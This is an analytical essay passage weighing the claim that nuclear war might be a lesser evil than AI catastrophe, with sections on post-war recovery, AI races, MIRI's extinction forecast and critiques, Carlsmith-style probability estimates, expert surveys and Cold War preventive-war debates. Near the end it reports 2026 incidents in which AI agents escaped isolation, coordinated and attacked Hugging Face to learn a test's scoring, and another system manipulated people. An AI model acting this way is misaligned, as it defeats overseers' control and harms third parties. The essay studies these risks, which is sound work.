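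**Knowledge.** Survivors would have books, machines to take apart and the seeds of modern crops. People rebuilding industry would not have to discover how steam engines and electricity work, as the first people to industrialise did. Practical skill is easier to lose than written knowledge, so simple industries would come back well before advanced chipmaking.

Early industry ran on coal that people could dig up with simple tools, and much of that coal is gone. MacAskill's main worry about recovery is this loss, and it is one of his reasons for wanting to leave the remaining coal in the ground. Survivors would still have some surface mines, charcoal, dams and enormous amounts of scrap metal, so a lack of fuel would be more likely to slow a recovery than to stop it.

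People took about ten thousand years to get from farming to industry, but survivors of a nuclear war would not have to start from the beginning. Recovery might take decades if several industrial countries came through intact, but it could take centuries if only scattered farming groups were left. These estimates are judgements, because nobody has seen a global industrial society collapse.

Evidence of recovery therefore only partly supports the AI version of the claim. Anyone who is confident that the survivors would rebuild fully should also expect them to face dangerous AI again.

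### How the survivors might use the time

It matters, then, what kind of people and governments would be in charge the second time. Brian Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, argues in his 2013 essay *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* that disasters which make war more likely could also speed up races between countries to build advanced AI and leave less room for compromise. He tentatively concludes that even someone with his priorities may have reason to prevent such disasters. That counts against the milder suffering-based version of the claim as well as the AI version.

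There are several reasons to think he is right. The survivors would have just learned that their enemies were willing to kill them by the million. Governments in that position tend to give power to soldiers and spend what they have on weapons. Surviving governments would also be short of doctors, engineers and workers, so they would want machines that could replace lost experts even more than governments do now. A cautious government would worry that a less cautious neighbour was getting ahead. McAleese argues that war in general makes dangerous technologies harder to slow down, because doing so takes cooperation, which becomes much harder when relations between countries break down.

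If the survivors banned advanced AI but rebuilt the chip industry for other purposes, they could create what McAleese calls a hardware overhang, an abundance of cheap and powerful computing hardware that AI developers could use. If the ban later failed, many groups could afford to build a superintelligence, including groups too poor to employ any safety researchers.

The opposing case is weaker but has some support. Disasters sometimes shock people into cooperation. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945, and after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the superpowers set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. The outcome also depends on who survives. Australia and New Zealand, among the places best able to feed themselves in a nuclear winter, are stable democracies. A world in which they had more influence would not necessarily be more reckless about AI.

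But the record after 1945 is mixed, even though the strongest countries came out of the Second World War with working governments. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The plan failed, and by 1949 two hostile powers had the bomb. Survivors of a nuclear war might also draw the wrong lesson for AI. If the war had started over a border, they would have good reason to fear nuclear weapons but no new reason to fear AI. They might learn more about AI if it had visibly helped to cause the war, but only after a huge number of people had died.

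Survivors would probably use the time worse than people are using it now, though nobody should be very confident in a judgement about societies that have never existed. Anyone who says the war would give people useful time is assuming the opposite, and has at least as much to prove.

### An AI race can also cause the war

A race to build AI could itself make nuclear war more likely, although the lesser-evil claim is usually put as a choice between nuclear war and dangerous AI. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways a race might lead to war.

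First, if AI makes fighting faster, leaders will have less time to think in a crisis, and some may be tempted to let machines decide when to launch. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to partly automate retaliation, and a weaker state that was falling behind might want a similar one.

Uncertainty about who is stronger could also start a war. Governments can count missiles and planes, but they can't count AI in the same way, and tests of what it can do are often wrong, so two countries could each believe they would win. Cyberattacks add to the uncertainty, because a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its systems.

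Fear that a rival will gain overwhelming power might also lead a country to consider preventive war, which is war to stop a threat that is expected but not imminent. The rival could promise not to abuse its advantage, but the country might not believe the promise because nobody could enforce it once the rival had that advantage.

Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would lead to an attack. Many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's AI programme, and the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Either one seems unlikely to go to war over research that looks harmless. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. An AI race would also add to the tension over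 Taiwan, where many AI chips are made. But AI could also help countries monitor arms agreements and avoid some misunderstandings, so its overall effect on the risk of war is uncertain.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI systems could help cause a nuclear war by making human errors worse, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

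*A mesterséges intelligencia a legtöbb háborús konfliktust atombombával próbálná megoldani* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, describes a study in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 21 war games against one another. Their options ran from diplomatic protest to nuclear attack. At least one side chose a nuclear strike in 95% of the games, and in 86% the conflict escalated further than a model had expected. These figures are alarming, but no lives depended on the models' choices, and a model might choose differently in a real war. Payne thinks it unlikely that any government would leave the decision to an AI, and the more realistic danger is that leaders would get advice from one.

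The other is a reported incident between the United States and China. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, wrote for CNN that a report circulated in the American military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* retells CNN's account in more detail. An analyst had given a chatbot classified intelligence and details from the ship's manifest, and the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result. Military aircraft were already in the air when more experienced analysts checked the underlying information and found the mistake.

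The story comes from four unnamed people who described the episode to CNN. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the detail about a boarding party to two of them. Neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to CNN's request for comment. The articles in the Indian press repeat CNN's reporting, so they don't confirm it. They also differ on whether the two most striking quotations, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", came from one source or two.

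Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, goes further and writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. The reported facts don't support that. Troops boarding a Chinese ship could have caused deaths and a serious crisis, but both governments would have had to make many more bad decisions before anyone used a nuclear weapon. If CNN's account is right, an AI error can get as far as a military operation before anyone catches it, but the incident isn't evidence of how likely such an error is to start a nuclear war.

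The world could suffer a nuclear war and then an AI catastrophe as well. Fear of losing a race to build superintelligence could lead two countries into nuclear war, and the survivors could eventually start racing again because they trust each other even less. Anyone who counts the prevention of an AI catastrophe as a benefit of the war has to subtract the chance that the survivors would cause one later. If that chance were as high as it had been before the war, the war would have killed all those people and delayed the catastrophe without making it less likely.

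## Testing forecasts that AI will almost certainly cause extinction

The AI version of the lesser-evil claim looks strongest if extinction is almost certain without a war. If the chance is only 10%, there is a 90% chance that the war would kill enormous numbers of people to prevent an extinction that would not have happened anyway. The best-known high forecast comes from MIRI, whose research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

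MIRI's forecast applies only if governments let the companies carry on, a condition that is easy to overlook. MIRI publishes the forecast to persuade governments to stop the companies. Someone can accept the 90% figure and still think a treaty would reduce the risk to almost nothing.

### The argument for near-certainty

Bensinger and colleagues build MIRI's case from four premises about superintelligent AI and a fifth about policy.

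1. **AI can go far beyond human ability.** In the game of Go, AI went in about a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding hardware to an AI is much easier than evolving a bigger brain.
2. **A superintelligence would pursue goals.** Companies want systems that do this because they are useful. The deeper reason is that solving a long problem means choosing steps that lead to a result and changing them when they fail, which is much the same thing as pursuing a goal. The system wouldn't need feelings or consciousness.
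3. **The goals would be the wrong ones.** Developers train an AI to behave in certain ways, but they don't write its goals and can't reliably read them afterwards. Watson's *Wenn jemand sie baut, sterben alle*, a Swiss summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives their favourite analogy. Evolution "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet people who use contraception satisfy the desires evolution gave them without doing so. An AI could behave well in training and then pursue something else in new circumstances.
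4. **A superintelligence with wrong goals would kill everyone.** More resources would help with almost any goal, and so would not being switched off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Bensinger and colleagues add that most of the states of the world such a system might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life.
5. **Governments can still prevent this** if they act forcefully enough.

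According to Watson, gradual progress would be enough for the argument, without AI suddenly improving itself, provided that AI eventually overtook people in every field. The argument also depends on people getting no second chance. In *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, Soares says that science usually advances by learning from failures, and that nobody would be left to learn from this one.

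MIRI has become more hopeful in public, or at least more practical. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that its co-founder announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" in 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke. Soares now tells Exame that readers should take the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a warning about a bus heading for a cliff. He says a tree on the cliff face might catch the bus, but it is sensible to stop the bus before arguing about the exact odds. In their first-anniversary review of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) also cite incidents from the past year in which AI systems escaped their developers' restrictions.

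### Where critics attack the premises

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that can keep rising. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that a later model will at some point be more intelligent than people in the same ordinary sense. That seems enough to defend the first premise. Pinker's point about experiments is a stronger objection to the fourth premise, because a system that had to test its plans in the physical world would be slower and easier to notice.

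Kaveh (2026) develops this objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He accepts that superintelligence is possible and that it could have bad goals. But he complains that writers spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. In *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario, an AI wipes out humanity in 2030 to make room for factories and solar panels. Kaveh thinks that moving so much material would take far longer, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being caught.

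Soares disagrees about the obstacle, arguing in his *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that overpowering humanity would mainly take very good thinking, and that a system with an internet connection could hire people for the physical work. Kaveh's objection is strong against forecasts of extinction by a particular early date, but weaker over several decades, since people would probably build many of the factories and robots themselves.

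Researchers also dispute whether AI would seek power at all. Some have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals would do so. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to these proofs, one of which Soares co-wrote in 2015. If he is right, the fourth premise could still be true, but it has not been proved, and the case for it rests on informal reasoning and on how real systems behave.

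The third premise is probably the hardest to confirm or rule out. In replies to Soares's comments, Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives some weight to the possibility that AI systems "just do what you train them to do". He thinks the evolution analogy is weak evidence, because as human desires drifted away from evolution's "goal", nothing detected the drift or tried to correct it. AI developers can do both. One reader commenting on the exchange finds MIRI's picture plausible but can't see how anyone could be more than 95% confident in it when everyone is still so confused about the concepts involved.

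An AI could know what people value without sharing those values, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. It is therefore a weak reply to MIRI to say that a superintelligence would respect human values because it understood them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes an example of this more optimistic view from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who does not believe such a system would fail to care that killing all humans is wrong.

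Other critics, such as the security expert Zack Korman, expect people to get a second chance. In Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a recorded debate from October 2026, Korman says he expects AI to cause serious harm well short of extinction, and people to then fight back and halt the dangerous work. Soares would answer that a superintelligence would not reveal itself in an attack it might lose. Korman's view depends on failures getting worse gradually enough for people to react, while MIRI's depends on at least one fatal failure arriving without a usable warning.

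Much of the public dispute seems to be about these forecasts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The two sides rarely disagreed about current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agree about today's technology and both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the study does not assess who is right. But if the pattern holds more widely, being nearly certain of extinction requires being nearly certain about forecasts and mechanisms that nobody has been able to test.

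### Multiplying the premises

One way to quantify such an argument is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) does this for the period up to 2070. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
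| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the dangerous systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer is about 5%, but it depends heavily on the inputs. Raising the two 40% estimates to 60% gives nearly 12%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his report, notes that a year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

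Carlsmith's figure also covers outcomes other than extinction. Like him, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims. People who had lost all power might still be alive, so extinction is at most as likely as the catastrophe he describes, and may be less likely.

Soares accepts that the risk is at least 5% and thinks the true figure is far higher. Carlsmith had also written a shorter version with three premises: the AI becomes feasible, safety turns out to be much harder than building something dangerous but attractive, and the dangerous systems then disempower humanity. Soares gives these 85%, 95% and 95%:

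*0.85 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77, or 77%*

He thinks even this is somewhat too low. Most of the remaining 23% comes from the chance that such AI arrives later than he expects. The other two estimates, which assume people build it by 2070, multiply to 90%, close to MIRI's published figure.

He also attacks the method. Cautious people avoid giving very high probabilities to anything uncertain, so the more steps there are, the lower the product gets. Someone who gives 80% to every step gets 51% from three steps and 26% from six, even if both versions describe the same events. Soares calls this the multi-stage fallacy. To show how it can work the other way, he splits survival into steps. Suppose that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture, and that a cautious person gives these 50%, 75% and 60%:

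*0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225, or a 22.5% chance of survival*

These estimates are illustrative, not his real ones. Someone can make either doom or survival look unlikely by choosing which one to break into steps.

Carlsmith replies that some claims do require several separate things to happen. A forecast that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them should get a very low probability. He also doubts that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions. If people had, say, a 30% chance of surviving when at least one was missing, the overall chance of survival would rise from 22.5% to about 46% (0.225 + 0.775 × 0.30).

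Both have a point. Splitting an argument into steps can lower the final estimate for no good reason, especially when the steps tend to be true or false together. But building the AI, failing to make it safe and losing to it are different events, and a person can reasonably be unsure about each. The method is therefore better for finding where people disagree than for producing a trustworthy total. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* (2026) is a more personal example. It raises an estimate of 3.38% from a year earlier, partly by lowering the chance that intelligence brings moral goodness from 30% to 15%. The decimal places don't mean much, because a few changes of mind can multiply the result by five.

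### Allowing for a flaw in the argument

A person can find no mistake in an argument and still suspect that there is one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for this. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability on the assumption that the calculation is watertight. The underlying theory might be wrong, or the model, or the arithmetic. If X is the event, the full probability is:

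*P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | unsound) × P(unsound)*

The vertical bar means "given that". The first half covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it isn't.

Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance of extinction, but has a 20% chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, suppose the risk is 5%. Then:

*P(extinction) = 0.99 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.792 + 0.010 = 0.802*

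So the 99% becomes about 80%. If the argument has an even chance of being sound, the estimate falls to 52%. On the same assumptions, keeping the estimate above 95% requires about 96% confidence that the argument is sound. That much confidence is hard to justify when the argument is about machines that nobody has built and informed people dispute most of its premises.

MIRI reasonably replies that a flaw in one argument for extinction doesn't make AI safe, because a superintelligence could go wrong in many ways. Bensinger and colleagues call it a fallacy to assume that good outcomes are as likely as bad ones just because we don't know what a superintelligence would do. If the risk were 90% even with the argument unsound, the total would be about 97% (0.792 + 0.180). The calculation doesn't determine which figure to use, but it shows that extinction is nearly certain only if the argument is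 very probably sound or extinction is very likely even if it isn't. Anyone who claims the second has to give separate reasons for it.

If Soares's 77% already includes his doubts about whether the premises are true, discounting it for those doubts again would make the estimate too low.

The rule also counts against very small estimates, and Ord and colleagues developed it mainly for those. Their test case was the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator whose safety studies gave tiny probabilities of disaster. Suppose a critic calculates a 0.1% risk of extinction from AI, but there is a 10% chance that the calculation is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.6%, six times the critic's estimate, and most of it comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

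### What forecasters and researchers say

The 2022 persuasion tournament also asked about AI, using the same definition of extinction as in its nuclear question. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. These figures are roughly five times those that the tournament's nuclear experts and superforecasters, respectively, gave for nuclear weapons. Participants argued for months and were rewarded for persuading others, but this did little to narrow the gap between the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts.

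Neither group had a good record on the speed of AI progress. Both gave less than a 10% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so that July. This is only a modest reason to distrust the tournament's lowest estimates, because forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI would learn mathematics may not have underestimated its chance of killing everyone.

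AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran a much larger survey in late 2023. Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They invited people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those contacted. Different respondents answered differently worded questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

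- The median chance that future AI advances would cause this was 5%.
- With the limit "within the next 100 years" added, the median was also 5%.
- When the question asked only about humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10%.

The third question describes one way the first outcome could happen, so its probability can't really be higher. Respondents seem to have reacted to the mention of losing control. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave the outcome at least a 10% chance. The survey shows that serious concern is common among AI researchers, but it doesn't measure the risk precisely. It also counts disempowerment together with extinction, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

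In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030 or so. The word "could" doesn't specify a probability. Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company. Hubinger agreed, and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". That is very high for an event of this kind, but it is compatible with a nearly 90% chance that it won't happen in that time.

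Leading figures in AI disagree widely about the risk of extinction. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number, and saying on another occasion that he thinks the risk is more than 50%. Exame reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, sees "zero chance".

Some people distrust the warnings because of who makes them. The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* argues that talk of doom excites investors, and points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. The worry is reasonable, but companies have a more obvious motive to call their products safe. Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*, also mentions that Coxon has pledged to donate his shares. Motives can explain why someone speaks up, but the forecast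 has to be judged on other evidence.

### Whether these numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such numbers. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents. The second is to use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of past impacts with a theory of how asteroids move. Neither works for extinction by AI, because it has never happened and no theory predicts how it would. The third is personal judgement, but nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging extremely rare events, because too few of them happen to compare with the forecasts.

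Survey evidence supports much of this. Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed by a factor of eight after months of discussion, and a change in wording doubled researchers' median answer.

But people still have to decide what to do. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to draw on, had warned against launching it. The paper argues that rough estimates are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options, because doing nothing could also be disastrous. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* notes that Carlsmith's original figure of 5% implies 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster by 2070, which the commenter considers a lot of confidence. Someone who refuses to give a number but acts as if AI were safe is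 relying on the same confidence without admitting it.

Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that would help whether the risk turned out to be large or small, such as independent safety tests and better protection against cyberattacks. A person could support both at a risk of 1% or 50%. The disagreement over the odds matters much more for policies with severe downsides. *Big Bang, Low Bar* sets a low bar for taking precautions against a huge disaster, but a nuclear war would itself be a huge disaster, so the same principle gives a strong reason not to cause one. Soares can ask people to stop the bus before they agree on the odds because stopping a bus does little harm, but the same argument doesn't justify a war that might kill billions.

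### What happened in 2026

By 2026, people could test these forecasts partly against the behavior of real systems. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the first escapes of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, inside OpenAI to May. The agents soon reached the internet, and in July they attacked other companies. The most serious known case was the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. The incident happened during a test of hacking ability, and METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

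This supports parts of MIRI's argument, because behaviour that critics could once call theoretical has now been observed. The agents pursued a result over many steps and took unauthorised actions because they helped achieve it. They also cooperated, which many people had assumed would be difficult for separate copies of a system. In a similar incident, one of Anthropic's systems manipulated people.

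Detection was also poor. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that OpenAI's first public account, at the end of July, made things look better than they were. The slow response did not lead to catastrophe this time, but Korman's hope that people will step in depends on them noticing problems early enough.

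The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and nothing in METR's finding suggests a plan against humanity. Defenders discovered the attack and contained it. The incident doesn't show that a system could defeat every government at once, or that developers will be unable to train this behaviour out of later models.

The evidence against these forecasts has similar limits. NDTV (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models "low" but says Anthropic does not yet have a plan to ensure that AI more capable than humans would obey its creators. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls. It later withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of what Mowshowitz calls alignment failures (*AI #188*). So developers find some dangerous behaviour before release and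 sometimes accept large costs because of it.

These interruptions were short, though. By November, OpenAI had released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. In February, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to stop developing models whose risks it could not control, on the grounds that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. A low rating for present models is also weak evidence about future ones. Soares tells Exame that today's AIs are safe because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity. If he is right, everyone should expect a period without disaster just before the danger begins, so such a period is not strong evidence against his view, and it isn't evidence for it either.

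Other recent evidence concerns speed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. He fears that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks that a loss of control during 2027 is realistic but unlikely. Faster progress is a good reason to worry more because it leaves less time for safety research, but it isn't evidence about what goals the resulting systems would have. An OpenAI employee quoted in the same post points out that the term "loss of control" also causes confusion, because some people use it to mean extinction and others use it to mean something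 much milder.

Suppose the year's incidents were twice as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. Someone who began the year thinking extinction was 10% likely should then move to about 18%, and someone who began at 90% should move to about 95%, so the two would still disagree enormously. The factor of two is only an illustration, and someone who had always expected such incidents in safe worlds too should use a smaller one.

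Korman and Soares could both have predicted a year of alarming but survivable failures, so how the failures change as models improve should be more informative. If developers correct this behaviour and more capable models misbehave less often, even when they can't tell that they are being tested, the third premise will look weaker. If the failures become harder to detect, or return in a new form after each correction, MIRI's forecast will deserve more weight.

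## Comparing the claim with its Cold War predecessors

Some people considered nuclear war the lesser evil long before anyone feared superintelligent AI. Between 1945 and the mid-1960s, several eminent people argued that an early war would be better than a worse one later, or that even a terrible war would be better than life under communism. Enough time has passed to compare what they expected with what happened.

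### Bertrand Russell and the Soviet bomb

The philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison in 1918 for his pacifist writing, so his statements after the Second World War surprised people. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Russell expected the Soviet Union to build its own, and feared that a war between the two would destroy civilisation.

Blitz's *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* quotes a September 1945 letter in which Russell told a friend that a war with Russia would begin with the destruction of London. In the letter he ranked an early war above a later one, since he thought only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

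Russell publicly recommended that a powerful alliance demand international control of atomic weapons under threat of war, and go to war if the Soviet Union refused. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, quotes a 1947 speech in which Russell called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. If it did not, he said, only one side would have atomic bombs, and the war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin". He was less confident in private. In November 1947 he told Albert Einstein that frightening Russia was the only hope of peace, and a slender one.

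His public optimism faded in 1948, after Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union kept rejecting the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. That April he published a ranking of possible outcomes. He put an agreement to divide the world into two zones first, an early war that America won second, a Russian victory third, and a draw, which would probably lead to another war, last. He thought the agreement unlikely and expected a war.

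In May he went further in a letter to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist. He wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without a war, and that a war would be worthwhile even if it left Western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", as he expected it would.

Scholars disagree about how to classify Russell's position. Perkins distinguishes between threatening war in the belief that the threat will work, threatening war in the belief that it won't, and attacking without conditions. He finds the first policy in Russell's public statements of 1945–47, the second only in the letter to Marseille, and the third nowhere. Blitz denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect about the death penalty to get a confession, not because the officer wants an execution.

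Douglas Lackey, another Russell scholar, thinks the condition made little difference, because under the 1945 version of the ultimatum the Soviet Union would have had to give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that it would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's finance minister, heard Russell speak at Westminster School in November 1948 and remembered him calling for a nuclear strike on humanitarian grounds. In the printed version, which is milder, Russell was asked about Britain's chances in another war. He said that if Soviet policy did not change, a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would be better than one afterwards, and that submission was unthinkable.

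In a later reply to Blitz, Perkins says he doesn't mind whether people call Russell's policy a form of preventive war, so long as they understand what it was. That seems right, since the dispute is partly about a label. It arises because Russell made several of the statements that people still confuse with one another. In his Westminster answer he ranked two wars, in his public speeches he proposed a threat, and in his letter to Marseille he accepted a war that he expected to happen. His contemporaries did not always notice the differences. Andrew Bone, who has edited Russell's papers, records that Cambridge University's Labour Club voted 28 to 8 in November 1950 to condemn Russell's statements on "the desirability of a preventive war".

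The condition is also a weaker defence of Russell than his supporters suggest. He admitted in a 1959 BBC interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Anyone who makes such a threat has to consider what happens if it fails, and Russell kept favouring it for some time after he lost confidence that it would work.

There were good reasons to doubt it. In 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan warned that threats could make it too damaging for Soviet leaders to back down. He recommended patient containment of Soviet expansion instead. Blitz sees Russell's failure to answer this argument publicly as a weakness. A quick victory was also unlikely, because the United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948, according to declassified American figures.

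The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the war Russell expected did not come. The world stayed divided into two blocs for about forty years, which was close to the outcome he had ranked best but thought unlikely. The Soviet Union then gave up communism, which he had considered even less likely.

### Von Neumann and the American government

John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to design the atomic bomb and to found game theory, went further than Russell. He reportedly thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable and said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" The quotation comes from a *Life* magazine article published after his death in 1957, so the wording may not be exact. Blitz points out that, on this view, the Soviet Union could do nothing to avoid the attack.

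The reasoning is strongest if war is certain, because waiting then only gives the enemy time to arm. If war is merely possible, an attack starts a war that might never have happened. Von Neumann's argument therefore depended heavily on his certainty that war would come, which was misplaced.

American officials considered the same idea and rejected it in NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950 that shaped American strategy for years. The paper forecast that by 1954 the Soviet Union would have enough bombs for a devastating surprise attack, but it advised against striking first. It argued that many Americans would find such a strike repugnant and that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive". It also argued that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, since Soviet armies could still overrun much of Europe and Asia, and that even after a victory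 it would be hard to build a satisfactory international order.

In a Gallup poll in July 1950, just after the Korean War began, 14% of Americans favoured declaring war on the Soviet Union at once. The following month the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. In 1952 President Truman drafted in his private journal, but never sent, an ultimatum that threatened to destroy Soviet and Chinese cities.

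His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, put the lesser-evil argument in its most sympathetic form. In 1953 he asked his Secretary of State whether their "duty to future generations" might require them to start a war at the best available moment. He feared that an endless arms race would either lead to war or force the country into dictatorship. But by the end of 1954 he had approved a policy that explicitly rejected preventive war.

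The Soviet Union built the large arsenal that NSC-68 had forecast, but it never used it against the United States, contrary to what the advocates of early war had expected. MIRI's forecast could fail in the same way if it is right about what AI systems can do but wrong about their goals.

### The debate over China's nuclear programme

The same argument came up again when China began work on a bomb. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". According to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that publishes declassified documents, Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert operations against the programme.

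Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, give the fullest account. The documents show that officials drew up contingency plans, approached the Soviet Union about joint action and held secret talks with Taiwan, although Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Kennedy reached his alarming conclusions before anyone in the government had carefully studied what a Chinese bomb would change or what an attack would achieve.

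Robert Johnson, a State Department official who did study these questions, was much less worried. He concluded in 1963 that a small Chinese arsenal would not alter the balance of power in Asia. He thought China would want it mainly to deter attacks on its territory, and that American strength would give China strong reason to stay cautious.

In April 1964 Johnson examined the case for attacking China's nuclear programme. The strongest argument was that destroying it might remove India's reason to build a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But the United States might not have found all the important sites, and China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Even a successful attack would probably delay China by only four or five years, after which its programme would be better protected. Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack if China were openly breaking a worldwide arms control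 treaty, but no such treaty existed. Yudkowsky's plan for unmonitored datacentres also relies on a worldwide treaty to make attacks acceptable to other countries.

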